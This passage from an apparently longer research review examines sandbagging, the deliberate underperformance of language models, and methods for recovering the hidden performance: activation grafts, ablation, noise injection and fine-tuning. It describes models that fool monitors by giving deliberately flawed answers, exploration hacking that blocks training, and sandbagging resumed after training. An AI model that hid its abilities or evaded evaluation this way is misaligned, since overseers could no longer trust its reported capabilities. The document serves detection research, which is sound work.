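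The threshold also explains the results in one model better than it predicts those in others. The measured curve comes from three runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Across the other locked models, Le and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the size of the honest coordinate and the success of ablation. An experimenter therefore cannot safely assume that setting the coordinate to zero moves it far enough, and has to take the target value from honest runs.

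### Results on multiple-choice questions

The main test covered eleven password-locked models from three families, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Le and colleagues used grade-school science questions from ARC-Easy and scored the answers by forced choice. They trained at least three locks per model with different random seeds and tested each on 100 held-out questions. The table gives recovery as a percentage of the gap, averaged over the locks, and includes the standard deviation for ablation.

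| Model | Gap (points) | Graft | Fine-tuning | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 80 | 98 | 102 | 34 ± 28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88 | 98 | 101 | 97 ± 4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96 | 98 | 100 | 61 ± 43 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98 | 94 | 100 | 6 ± 9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 94 | 101 | 101 | 77 ± 32 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90 | 99 | 103 | 90 ± 9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77 | 101 | 99 | 96 ± 6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 82 | 96 | 92 | 68 ± 33 |
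| Gemma-2-2B | 82 | 98 | 90 | 25 ± 31 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85 | 99 | 102 | 74 ± 25 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 96 | 100 | 100 | 101 ± 2 |

The graft recovered 94% to 101% and fine-tuning 90% to 103%, while edits along a random direction recovered 0% or 1%. Most differences between the graft and fine-tuning are within the variation between runs. Fine-tuning changed the weights and needed correct answers, while the graft left the weights unchanged and needed activations from honest runs.

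Recovery from ablation ranged from 6% to 101% and often differed widely between locks on the same model. A threshold in the component along the edited direction would produce this pattern. On Qwen2.5-14B, for example, the average of 61% and standard deviation of 43 points could come from two locks on which setting the component to zero crossed the threshold and one on which it did not. Whether ablation worked would then depend on chance differences in training.

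The graft also worked on locks trained on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity, recovering 97% to 102% of the gap in a 1.5-billion- and a 14-billion-parameter model. Le and colleagues had recovered 99% with another kind of lock, in a small model that learned to sandbag by reinforcement learning. They repeated that test on two other models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, and recovered 101% and 95%.

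Le and colleagues had made all these locks themselves, so they ran a more demanding test on another team's models. Hofstätter and colleagues had released these password-locked models with *The Elicitation Game* (2025), a benchmark on which activation steering had failed. The same procedure as before recovered 99% of the gap on the released Mistral-7B-Instruct and 94% on the base version of Mistral-7B, but only 44% on Gemma-2-9B. The model family cannot explain this partial result, because the graft recovered 99% on Le and colleagues' own locks for Gemma-2-9B. The two teams' locks used different questions and different training, and either difference could have changed how the suppression works.

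A separate study, *Routing Subspaces* (2026), supports the general idea with a different lock. The researchers fine-tuned models to do worse on science questions presented as a capability test than on the same questions presented as a user's query. They took the difference between average activations under the two framings and edited the coordinate along it at four neighbouring layers:

*h* − λ(*h*·*v*)*v*

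Setting λ = 1 ablates the direction, and λ = 2 reverses the sign of the coordinate. On Gemma-2-2B, editing the runs under both framings raised accuracy under the test framing from 16.3% to 46.0%. Accuracy under the user framing was 44.7% before the edit, so *R* was about 1.05. If the edit had only made the model guess, accuracy would have been about 25% and *R* about 0.31. Ablating only the test-framed runs also closed nearly the whole gap. Removing random directions or directions for unrelated contrasts, such as formal versus casual language, had almost no effect.

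The same study tested four models on three behaviours: sandbagging, refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated opinion). The edit clearly narrowed the gap in ten of the twelve combinations, and both failures involved sycophancy. For sandbagging, the edit narrowed the gap in all four models but did not always close it completely. The researchers suggest that in the failed cases more than one direction carried the behaviour, or that they had edited the wrong layers.

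These results may also help explain why steering had little effect when Nguyen and colleagues applied their evaluation-awareness probes to a model they had only prompted to sandbag. In *Routing Subspaces*, fine-tuning had created the direction that worked. That direction was nearly at right angles to the one that separated the same framings in the original model, with a cosine similarity below 0.19 in every case tested. A model's representation of being tested can therefore differ from the signal that makes it underperform on the test.

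### Whether the edit only disrupts a prompt

Some of this evidence may show only that the edit restores accuracy by disrupting an instruction to answer wrongly. The prompted test models receive this instruction in a sentence before each question, and deleting that sentence would also restore their accuracy. The maths experiment on QwQ-32B has the same weakness, because the model was instructed to be dishonest.

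Fine-tuned password locks avoid the problem because their locked prompt contains no instruction to underperform. In Tan and colleagues' password-locked models, the prompt contains only the question and its options. The model answers wrongly because training has changed its weights, so the edit has no instruction to disrupt. Tan and colleagues' reinforcement-trained models answer the same prompt correctly, and it serves as their honest condition. Le and colleagues obtained their eleven-model results on locks of this kind, and the graft did not lower accuracy when the password was present.

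The case is less clear for the reinforcement-trained models. Their locked prompt adds a notice that an evaluation is in progress, and an edit could restore accuracy by hiding that notice from later layers. But the notice contains no instruction to answer incorrectly. The models' tendency to do so comes from training, and the edit stops it.

A narrower version of the objection still applies even to password locks. Since the target coordinate comes from runs with the password, the graft may work by imitating the password's effect. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants the locked model's answers. But a model that sandbags strategically may have no password whose effect the graft could imitate, and an evaluator may have no honest runs from which to read the target.

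### Refusal directions

The idea that one direction can control a whole behaviour owes much to research on refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model they found a direction by subtracting average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones. Removing this direction largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, one steered model declined because it said yoga could be dangerous. Adding the direction was an important test because removing it might have stopped refusals only by damaging the model, and damage would not make a model write a fluent refusal.

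Later researchers confirmed that a direction can control refusal but found that others can too. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) uses gradient descent to search for directions that produce or prevent refusal. As *Minionese* (2026) summarizes the result, whole families of directions, arranged in cones, can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares eleven categories of refusal, some based on safety policy and others on requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Each category had its own direction, but steering along any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing too little and too much. Ablation left other components of refusal in place.

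*Minionese* describes experiments by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. A model that has stopped refusing may therefore still represent the request as harmful, and that information could lead it to hold back in another way.

### Why removing refusal need not remove sandbagging

Researchers can tell at once whether an edit has removed a refusal, even if they do not know the right answers. But to recognize a plausible wrong answer, they need the correct answer, an honest run for comparison, or some reading of the model's internal state.

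*Strategic Dishonesty* shows that a model can pretend to comply instead of refusing. The researchers gave more than 80 models harmful requests and three options: refuse, comply, or pretend to comply by giving a deliberately flawed answer. Many preferred to pretend. When models were told to produce such answers, they fooled every output-only monitor the researchers tested. The researchers do not classify this behaviour as sandbagging, because the model is deceiving a malicious user and not an evaluator. But to a reader the answer looks the same as a sandbagged one, since both appear to be serious attempts and are wrong on purpose. Editing out the tendency to refuse would leave a model free to pretend, and training it out could do the same. Bypassing refusal can also lower the quality of a model's answers, so compliance is not evidence of full effort.

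Models rarely refuse the multiple-choice questions common in sandbagging research, so an edit has hardly any refusal to remove. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B questions about hazardous knowledge with and without answer options. The models refused a substantial share of the open-ended questions but almost none of the multiple-choice ones. They also answered the multiple-choice versions about equally well whether or not they tended to refuse the open-ended ones.

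The activations of Llama-3.1-8B fit this pattern. For questions the model usually refused in open-ended form, the cosine similarity between its activations and the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12. For the multiple-choice versions, it was about 0.035, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. The pattern was much weaker in Qwen3-8B. When Epifantsev and colleagues removed the refusal direction from runs on multiple-choice questions, the probabilities of the answer letters barely changed. This suggests that the direction carries information about refusing but not about the answer.

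Neither model was sandbagging, so the experiment does not show what the same edit would do to a model that was. But a locked model that picks a wrong letter on nearly every question is answering rather than refusing, and its low score comes from how it chooses among the letters. Removing the refusal direction barely affected that choice in the models tested.

### More than one direction can unlock a model

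Research on the withholding direction has changed in a similar way to research on refusal. In *Activation Flow*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) unlocked models with a direction almost unrelated to the one they got from honest runs. They used 40 questions with known answers to search for a single vector that, when added to the activations, would raise the correct letter's logit on every question. They tested three models, each locked once by a prompt and once by fine-tuning. Average accuracy on held-out ARC-Easy questions rose from 5% to 85%, compared with 92% for the honest models, so *R* was about 0.92. The median absolute cosine similarity between the new direction and the honest one was 0.05. The new direction also opened two fine-tuned locks on which a graft along the honest direction had failed.

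Different directions can have the same effect because an activation has far more dimensions than there are answer logits to change. An activation in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers, while 40 questions with four options each have 160 answer logits. Specifying the change in every logit therefore puts 160 conditions on the added vector. If these conditions are independent, the vector can still vary in 3,424 dimensions without affecting those logits, at least for small changes. A researcher can search for and find many directions that unlock the model, but few random directions will work, because most of a random vector lies in dimensions that hardly affect the answers.

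A successful edit shows that changing the coordinate along one direction is enough to restore the answers, but not that the model itself uses that direction to hold back. Someone who only needs the answers can ignore this distinction. It matters to a developer who wants to monitor the coordinate for sandbagging, because the coordinate may not reliably indicate whether the model is holding back.

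## The view that random noise is enough to break the underperformance

A graft needs a target value from honest runs, and an evaluator may have none. Noise injection does not need them. The evaluator adds small random numbers to the model's weights, tests the altered model and checks whether its score has gone up. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, developed the method and first posted their results in 2024. The argument for it has three steps:

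1. A sandbagging model still has the skill, and holding back is an extra behaviour on top of it.
2. The extra behaviour breaks more easily than the skill.
3. Some amount of noise will therefore stop the model from holding back while leaving it able to do the task.

Test models usually still have the skill, because a password or an honest prompt brings it out. The claim that sandbagging is fragile is less certain, though there are reasons to expect it. A model learns science over all of its original training, while a password lock can be trained with 160 questions, and one sentence can prompt a model to sandbag. Sandbagging can also take more work than answering, because a model that scores well below chance has to find the right option to avoid it. The main assumption of *An update on Sandbagging Detection through Model Degradation* (2024), an early account of the project, is that sandbagging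 is more complex than showing one's real ability. A model could defeat the method only if its sandbagging withstood noise better than its general abilities did. A hostile developer might arrange that by adding noise while training the lock.

Even if sandbagging is more fragile than the skill it hides, there may be no noise level that removes only the sandbagging. Noise strong enough to stop it may also destroy half the skill.

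### How noise injection works

Tice and colleagues replace every weight *w* in the model with

*w*′ = *w* + σε

where ε is a separate random number for each weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The strength σ is the same for all weights. The researchers raise it in steps from 0 to 0.01 and score the model on a benchmark at each step. One set of random numbers may help where another does not, so they repeat the sweep with a handful of sets, called draws or seeds, and keep the best score. The method involves no training, and reloading the original weights undoes it.

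Noise with σ = 0.01 can substantially disturb a layer's output. Each number a layer computes is a weighted sum of its inputs *x*, and the noise changes that sum by a random amount with standard deviation σ|*x*|, where |*x*| is the length of the input vector. If the original weights are typically about 0.02 in size and vary independently, the sum is typically about 0.02|*x*|. The noise in each layer would then be half as large as the signal, and every later layer would receive the disturbed result as input.

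The noise changes every weight, including those responsible for the sandbagging, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose a layer, find a direction or know the password. The evaluator still needs an answer key to tell whether the score has risen.

Tice and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice benchmarks. Some of their models sandbagged because of a prompt and others because of training. Honest models tended to lose accuracy as the noise increased, while sandbagging models sometimes gained it. Password-locked models regained part of their performance. Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion parameters, regained its full performance in a setting where it had underperformed without being instructed to. The useful range of σ was narrow, so a coarse sweep could miss it.

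### Results on prompted models

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) used noise injection as a baseline for their own method in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*. They prompted four models with both an instruction and an incentive to underperform. They tuned every method on 400 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, then measured accuracy on other MMLU questions, the hazardous-knowledge benchmark WMDP, and ARC-Challenge, a harder set of school science questions than ARC-Easy. Each cell in the table gives accuracy before noise, then the mean and standard deviation over five trials with noise. The accuracies before noise are calculated from the reported gains.

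| Model | MMLU (%) | WMDP (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.3 → 33.0 ± 2.8 | 24.8 → 33.1 ± 4.3 | 16.5 → 45.5 ± 6.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3 → 56.5 ± 7.8 | 30.3 → 49.0 ± 5.1 | 17.8 → 74.7 ± 11.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3 → 45.9 ± 8.2 | 48.8 → 42.4 ± 6.9 | 47.5 → 53.3 ± 14.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5 → 40.7 ± 19.3 | 14.5 → 24.7 ± 16.9 | 6.5 → 30.3 ± 30.3 |

Random noise clearly worked on Qwen3-32B, which reached 74.7% on ARC-Challenge, close to the 77% it reached after full fine-tuning on four correct demonstrations. Noise did much less for Mistral-24B, which reached 33% on MMLU, compared with 68% after fine-tuning, and it lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on two of the three benchmarks.

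Llama-3.3-70B's results varied greatly between trials, which the averages don't show. A shift to random guessing could also account for 18.5 of the 23.8 points the model gained on ARC-Challenge. On WMDP, its average with noise was no better than guessing.

Random guessing cannot explain gains on problems where the model has to produce a number. *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities* describes a small replication on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. The researcher, a student on the ARENA training programme, prompted Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to be much less capable at maths than normal, then tested it on 350 problems with ten seeds and five noise levels. Accuracy under the sandbagging prompt rose towards the normal level for some seeds but not for others.

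The model sandbagged crudely, mainly by skipping the working and guessing a number, and how often it did this closely predicted its accuracy at each setting. The sandbagging prompt had also told it to reason step by step, so skipping the working already disobeyed part of the prompt. The noise may have made the model more likely to follow that part. When it wrote out its working again, much of its accuracy returned.

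In a few transcripts, the sandbagging model may have used subtler methods. In one problem, a sea monster eats a ship once every hundred years, and the model calculated as if it ate one every year. In another, the model took the less natural reading of an ambiguous phrase about the price of cheese. The student admits that these could be ordinary mistakes, and the project did not establish whether noise corrects such errors.

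Two other observations from the replication complicate the idea that noise gradually wears away a fragile behaviour. With some seeds, a little noise made the sandbagging model perform worse, while more of the same noise made it perform better. Even without added noise, small changes in the prompt's wording determined whether the model sandbagged at all, so its sandbagging was probably easier to disrupt than most.

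### Why password locks resist noise

Noise injection does much worse on trained locks. Le and colleagues used it as a baseline on the same eleven password-locked models they had unlocked with the graft. It recovered 0% of the gap on six models, 1% on four and 3% on the last.

Niyigaba and colleagues had no more success using noise on the locked Mistral models released by Hofstätter and colleagues. With noise, the two password-locked versions answered about 15.5% of questions correctly, which is worse than guessing. With five solved examples in the prompt, the base version scored 58% and the instruction-tuned one 51%, so both could do far better. The two circuit-broken versions scored 0.0% and 0.1% with noise.

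Taylor and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison, because they used one procedure on both kinds of sandbagging. After the auditing game, they added noise through randomly initialized adapters, which is a cheaper way to disturb the weights than changing each one independently. They summarized each result with an improvement ratio:

ξ = best accuracy over all noise levels and seeds / average accuracy without noise

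ξ was typically about 2 for models prompted to sandbag, but it averaged 1.09 for the password-locked models Cedar and Oak on tasks where they were sandbagging.

Part of that difference comes from the ratio itself, since these locks left less accuracy to recover. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, Cedar scored 75% when locked and 90% with the password, so full recovery would have needed a ratio of only 1.2. Across the five combinations of model and task with the largest gaps, full recovery would have required ratios from 1.2 to 1.9. An average of 1.09 is still well short of that. Results varied, though, and on BIG-Bench Hard the best setting gave Cedar a ratio of about 1.25, enough to close the whole gap.

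One likely reason for the difference is what triggers the sandbagging. A prompted model underperforms because of an instruction in its input, so if noise blurs that instruction, the model goes back to answering normally. A password-locked model underperforms unless it detects the password, so noise that damages the detection leaves it locked. The reinforcement-trained model of Le and colleagues loosely fits this explanation, because it underperforms only when the prompt mentions an evaluation, and random directions recovered more of its gap than they did on the password locks. But a slight shift towards guessing could have produced that larger recovery.

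The distance to the threshold is another obstacle. In the password-locked Qwen2.5-1.5B that Le and colleagues examined, the coordinate along the withholding direction had to move from −28 to about +31 before the model answered correctly, a distance of 59. Activations in this model have 1,536 numbers, and a random shift spreads over all of them. Its component along any one direction is typically its total length divided by √1536, or about 39. For a typical component to reach 59, the shift would need a length of about

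59 × 39 ≈ 2,300

This is 24 times the distance between the locked and honest coordinates, and half of such shifts would go the wrong way. A disturbance of that size would probably destroy the answer too. The calculation is a better explanation for the failure of random directions than for that of weight noise, because weight noise can also disable whatever part of the network writes the locked value. Still, it shows that a behaviour can be easy to remove with a precise edit and hard to remove with a random one, a distinction missing from the argument for noise.

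### Differences between the studies

These results conflict with the partial unlocking that Tice and colleagues reported, though differences in method may explain some of this. Tice and colleagues kept the best noise draw, while Niyigaba and colleagues averaged five draws. This difference matters a great deal for prompted Llama-3.3-70B but hardly at all for the Mistral locks, where the standard deviation was 1.5 to 2.8 points. The best of five draws from a normal distribution averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so even the best Mistral trial would probably have scored below 20%.

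A more serious possibility is that the noise was the wrong strength. Le and colleagues do not state the range of σ or the number of draws used for their noise baseline, and because the useful range is narrow, a poor choice of σ could produce 0% on every model. Niyigaba and colleagues tuned their settings on MMLU, whereas Hofstätter and colleagues built their locks with WMDP questions. If those locks were weak or absent on MMLU, tuning there could not have found the noise level that unlocks the models.

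The locks also differ. Le and colleagues trained theirs for three passes over the data with a wrong letter as the target, and most of the locked models scored far below chance, whereas Cedar imitates a weaker model. A lightly trained lock may leave the model close enough to its threshold for a modest disturbance to push it across, while a heavily trained lock may not. To test this, researchers would have to run the same sweep on locks that differ only in the amount of training, and publish every draw.

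The type of task only partly explains whether noise improves performance. Noise failed on Le and colleagues' forced-choice questions, which require only a single letter. Taylor and colleagues saw some gains on hacking puzzles and noughts and crosses, which take many steps, though results on these tasks varied more. But Le and colleagues note that an earlier test of noise found little improvement in written mathematics.

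None of these differences explains the contrast between prompted and locked models, which appears within both the work of Taylor and colleagues and that of Niyigaba and colleagues. Noise can disrupt an instruction to underperform, but it has been unreliable at best on trained locks.

### A rise in score as a warning sign

Noise might still help detect sandbagging even when it recovers little of the missing skill. According to the 2024 project update, the team could not bring out a model's full performance, so it was developing noise injection as a way to flag possible sandbagging instead. If honest models only get worse when an evaluator adds noise, then any clear improvement is suspicious, even a small one.

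Taylor and colleagues found that the premise fails. Cedar and Oak had an average ratio of 1.09 on the tasks where they were sandbagging and 1.04 when they were performing well, for example with the password. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.018), but the spread within each group was larger than the gap between them. An evaluator who saw a ratio of 1.06 on an unfamiliar model could not tell whether it was sandbagging.

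Some of the apparent improvement comes from choosing the best run. Suppose noise has no effect on a model whose true accuracy is 50%. On 100 questions, its score has a standard deviation of 5 points from luck. If an evaluator tries five noise levels with five seeds each, and the runs vary independently, the best of the 25 scores will average about 60%, for a ratio of 1.2. Scores from runs on the same questions are strongly correlated, so the real inflation is smaller, but it always raises the ratio. Retesting the best setting on new questions would remove it.

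Luck does not explain all of the gains in honest conditions. Taylor and colleagues compared each fine-tuned model with the original model the red team had started from, and measured how much accuracy it had lost on each task. Noise tended to help more when the loss was larger, with a correlation of 0.74. The relationship was about the same with and without the password. Improvement under noise therefore seems to be a sign that a model is performing below its potential, whether because it is sandbagging or because fine-tuning damaged it. Oak, for example, improved on BIG-Bench Hard and on a set of graduate-level science questions, although the red team had not meant it to sandbag on either.

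According to the paper's appendix, noise had one apparent success: it raised Oak's score at noughts and crosses, where Oak sandbagged, but not on MMLU, where Oak did not sandbag. Elsewhere in the paper, however, hacking puzzles are the only task on which Oak sandbags. If that is right, Oak was not sandbagging at noughts and crosses, and the rise in its score there is another false alarm.

The procedure also takes a lot of computation for long tasks. Testing five noise levels with five seeds each requires 25 complete runs of the benchmark, and a hacking puzzle can involve many rounds of commands and replies.

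### Using the noisy model to do the work

Someone who wants the withheld work does not care whether the model was sandbagging or poorly trained. A noisy copy that solves more problems is useful either way, but it is hard to tell which copy that is.

The MMLU results for Llama-3.3-70B show how much depends on the choice. Its average accuracy with noise was 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 19.3 points. If the draws follow a roughly normal distribution, the best of five would score on average about

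40.7 + 1.16 × 19.3 ≈ 63%

An evaluator with an answer key can find the best-scoring copy, but a user without one has to pick at random and can expect a score of 41%. The best score is therefore a fair estimate of what the model can be made to do, provided someone checks it on fresh questions, but a poor estimate of how much help a user will get on problems nobody has solved.

The user could choose the noise on a task with known answers and then keep the same copy for the real task. Niyigaba and colleagues similarly tuned the noise on MMLU and applied it to the other benchmarks. The settings carried over well for Qwen3-32B but lowered GPT-OSS-20B's WMDP score by 6 points. The approach also assumes that the model sandbags on both tasks. A selective sandbagger like Oak works normally on most tasks with answer keys, so there would be no hidden performance to recover on them, and the user could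 not tell a useful draw of noise from a useless one.

A majority vote among the copies does not solve the problem if most of them are still sandbagging. If noise restores the skill in one copy out of five and the other four give the same wrong answer, that answer wins the vote.

Noise is more promising where a computer can check the result, as with a program that must pass tests or a formal proof. If one in twenty draws of noise restored the skill, 60 draws would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one success. The user could run them all and keep whatever passed. Because each draw produces a different model, this might solve problems that the original model gets wrong however often it is sampled. But nobody has shown a one-in-twenty success rate for strong password locks, and the rate may be close to zero for the locks of Le and colleagues.

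Many valuable tasks allow only partial checking. In a security review, the overseer can confirm each bug that a noisy copy reports. If the copy reports none, the code may be safe, the model may still be holding back, or the noise may have damaged its ability to find bugs.

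## The view that only training recovers full performance

Noise injection moves every weight at random. Fine-tuning also moves the weights, but uses examples of good work to decide which way each one should go. A researcher takes a problem *x* and a correct answer made up of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, and computes

loss = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

The loss is high when the model gives the correct tokens low probabilities. The training software calculates how the loss depends on each weight, adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats.

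Some researchers would rather train a suspect model than edit it while it runs, because training doesn't require them to know where the suppression is or what honest activations look like. Training can also change the model's behavior across many layers and in ways that depend on the input, whereas a graft writes the same value into every run.

### Why a few demonstrations can unlock a whole task

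The first systematic evidence came from Greenblatt and colleagues, who fine-tuned their password-locked models on demonstrations without using the password. GPT-4 generated the demonstrations for programming and mathematics. For these tasks and for explaining faults in code, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations.

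One program cannot teach a model to program. The locked model already has two ways of responding, a strong one and a weak one, and training only has to change which of them it uses when the password is missing. Suppose the model starts with odds of one in a million for the strong style, and each token of a good solution is 1.1 times as likely under that style as under the weak one. A 400-token demonstration then favours the strong style by a factor of

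1.1⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁶

which easily outweighs the starting odds. A multiple-choice letter is much weaker evidence. If the strong style picks the right letter 90% of the time and the weak style 30%, each answer multiplies the odds by only 3, and it takes 13 answers to overcome odds of one in a million.

Gradient descent doesn't update odds in this way, and MMLU took far more than 13 examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that short answers are easier to memorize. A model can fit one question by memorizing the letter of its answer, without changing how it answers any other question.

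*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a measure of how much information a model has to learn from its training examples. The measure is the total amount by which the loss during training exceeds the final loss on new examples. A model that already has the skill should need less information to reach its best performance than one that has to learn it.

Unlocking also spread beyond the demonstrated problems. Greenblatt and colleagues trained on 512 demonstrations from one area of mathematics, or from one level of difficulty, and recovered performance on the others. In a model locked on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations of one also improved performance on the other. Transfer between MMLU subjects was less even. Some unlocking spread between areas even when each had its own password, although those locks were weaker. Demonstrations from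 areas outside the lock's training data did not work well.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Models trained on demonstrations from Llama-7B, a weaker model that made many mistakes, did better than Llama-7B but often stayed well below their own performance with the password. More demonstrations did not close the gap. The models also have to be able to imitate the demonstrations. On code critiques, models trained on reference answers performed worse than they did with the password, while models trained on answers from the strong model used to build the lock came very close to that performance.

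These locks may have been easy to remove because the researchers added them to finished models. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on a toy task that applies a sequence of simple functions to four numbers. Models locked throughout training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards, but still only a small amount.

### Training with a grader

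If nobody can write a good demonstration, a developer may still be able to recognize a good answer. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. One version that Greenblatt and colleagues used, called expert iteration, repeats the following steps 50 times:

1. The model attempts 640 problems, once each.
2. A grader marks each attempt as correct or incorrect.
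3. The researchers fine-tune the model on the best 64 attempts, choosing at random among ties.

The results depend on how often the locked model succeeds at the start. If it solves 10% of the problems, the first round produces about 64 correct attempts, enough to fill the training set. If it solves 0.1%, the first round produces fewer than one correct attempt on average, and nearly all the training examples are wrong answers.

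Expert iteration recovered most of the performance on programming and code critiques. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is very bad at the task. It failed when the locked model had learned to produce tokens at random. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that even the successes may overstate how well the method works, because they had first trained the weak models to imitate the strong ones. That left some good attempts to reward, but a real sandbagging model might produce none.

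### Comparison with prompting and steering

Hofstätter and colleagues compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning in *The Elicitation Game*, testing password-locked and circuit-broken models on multiple-choice questions and code generation. According to Le and colleagues, both prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden ability, steering failed, and only fine-tuning worked on code generation. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning wherever possible.

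The steering they tried was additive, at places in the network they chose by hand. The multiple-choice result is evidence against one form of steering, not against activation edits in general, because the graft later unlocked some of the same models. Prompting had also worked on those questions, so the evidence that only training works comes mainly from the code results.

### One demonstration in the auditing game

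In the second phase of their auditing game, Taylor and colleagues let the blue team train the suspect models. For each task, the team trained the suspect model for many passes on one transcript of Claude Opus 4, a stronger model, solving a problem that the suspect model had struggled with. They kept the version that scored highest on the evaluation. Using the same evaluation to choose the version and to report its score inflates the score somewhat, but chance cannot plausibly explain the largest gains.

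Cedar, which sandbagged on most tasks, ended up above its password score every time, and the blue team now identified it correctly. The team ran out of time before training Oak on the hacking puzzles where it sandbagged. When the researchers later trained Oak on them, its accuracy rose by 35 percentage points.

Training on a different task worked only for Cedar. Training on one transcript of graduate-level science raised Cedar's score on hacking puzzles by 17 points, and most other tasks transferred as well. Oak improved by 7 points on general reasoning after training on a reasoning transcript, but its hacking score did not change. This is probably because Oak was already working honestly on the reasoning questions, so training on correct answers to them had no suppression to remove. A developer who can check a model only on easy tasks may therefore fail to remove sandbagging on harder ones.

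The blue team also trained the models to comply with harmful requests. The refusal rate soon fell to almost zero, but scores on most tasks went down. Earlier researchers, including Hofstätter and colleagues, had unlocked models with anti-refusal training. Taylor and colleagues point out that this earlier work often used training data much closer to the tests. The earlier success may therefore have come from practice on similar questions rather than from removing refusals.

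### Weak demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning

A single good demonstration is easy to get for school science, but may be impossible to get for a research problem that only the suspect model can solve. In *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) asked whether a supervisor weaker than the model could still recover the model's full performance. They trained models to sandbag on mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming. Fine-tuning on the weak supervisor's demonstrations broke the sandbagging, and reinforcement learning then recovered full performance.

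When the supervisor was much weaker, fine-tuning alone left the models below their full ability, as Greenblatt and colleagues had found with the Llama-7B demonstrations. Reinforcement learning alone almost always led to reward hacking, in which the model learns to earn high scores without doing better work.

A simple example suggests why the order matters. Suppose a sandbagging model solves 0.1% of problems and the grader wrongly accepts 5% of bad answers. Out of 10,000 attempts, the grader passes at most 10 correct answers and about 500 wrong ones, so training mostly rewards wrong answers. If weak demonstrations first raise the success rate to 20%, the grader can pass up to 2,000 correct answers and about 400 wrong ones. Training then mostly rewards real solutions, although the wrong answers that pass can still teach the model to exploit the grader.

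This result weakens the objection that training requires an expert who is at least as good as the model. The supervisor still has to provide a sufficiently accurate grader and demonstrations good enough to break the sandbagging.

### Whether training reveals a skill or adds one

Unlike a password, training may teach the model something new. Training raised Oak's score by 35 points, whereas the password had raised it by only 13. Recovery measured against the password would be *R* = 35/13, or about 2.7. Some of the extra 22 points may come from the demonstration repairing damage done by earlier training, and some from new skill.

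The noughts and crosses results show that a gain can be weak evidence of hidden ability. One demonstration brought most of the models close to 100%, including ones that had never sandbagged. The opponent always responded the same way, so a model could win by repeating the demonstrated moves. Other gains in honest models are harder to explain. The small trusted model improved by 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks after training on one of them, and by the same amount after training on a programming transcript.

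As with noise, such gains are a problem only for an evaluator who wants to know whether the original model was holding back. Short training runs reduce the problem but don't remove it, since one demonstration can teach little of a difficult skill.

### Models that behave differently after training

The success of Ryd and colleagues depended on the models being unable to tell training from deployment. Models that could tell the difference could do well in training and sandbag again afterwards. Training has little effect on a model that already gives correct answers during training, because its loss is low and its weights hardly change. Whatever causes the later sandbagging therefore remains.

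Taylor and colleagues describe a related problem in reinforcement learning called exploration hacking. A model could underperform so consistently that training never produces a good attempt to reward. Weak demonstrations could remedy this if the model cannot recognize them as training data.

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, also raise a practical difficulty. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* describes tests on gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning model that the researchers prompted to sandbag only on olympiad mathematics. They trained it on answers from a weaker model, gpt-4.1-nano. When they let gpt-oss-20b reason first, its plan often contradicted the answer they then trained it to give, and it got worse at mathematics. Leaving the reasoning empty avoided this but made training look different from ordinary use, which a strategic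 model could exploit.

In the same tests, training on unrelated conversations in which the assistant talked like a pirate recovered much of the model's mathematical performance, but only when the sandbagging prompt was present during training. The researchers then trained the model on good programs written in reply to requests for deliberately bad ones, and its performance returned. It also returned after training on good programs written in reply to requests for pirate-themed comments. In both cases the model had become worse at following its system prompt, which contained the instruction to sandbag. These results may therefore not apply to a model that sandbags for reasons of its own, because it would have no such instruction to ignore.

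### Conflicting results on password-locked models

Fine-tuning recovers the performance of password-locked models less consistently than its supporters suggest. Le and colleagues recovered 90% to 103% of the gap on their eleven models. Niyigaba and colleagues got much worse results on the Mistral-7B models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations over five runs. "Prefill" means that the researchers wrote the first words of the model's reply, committing it to give the correct answer.

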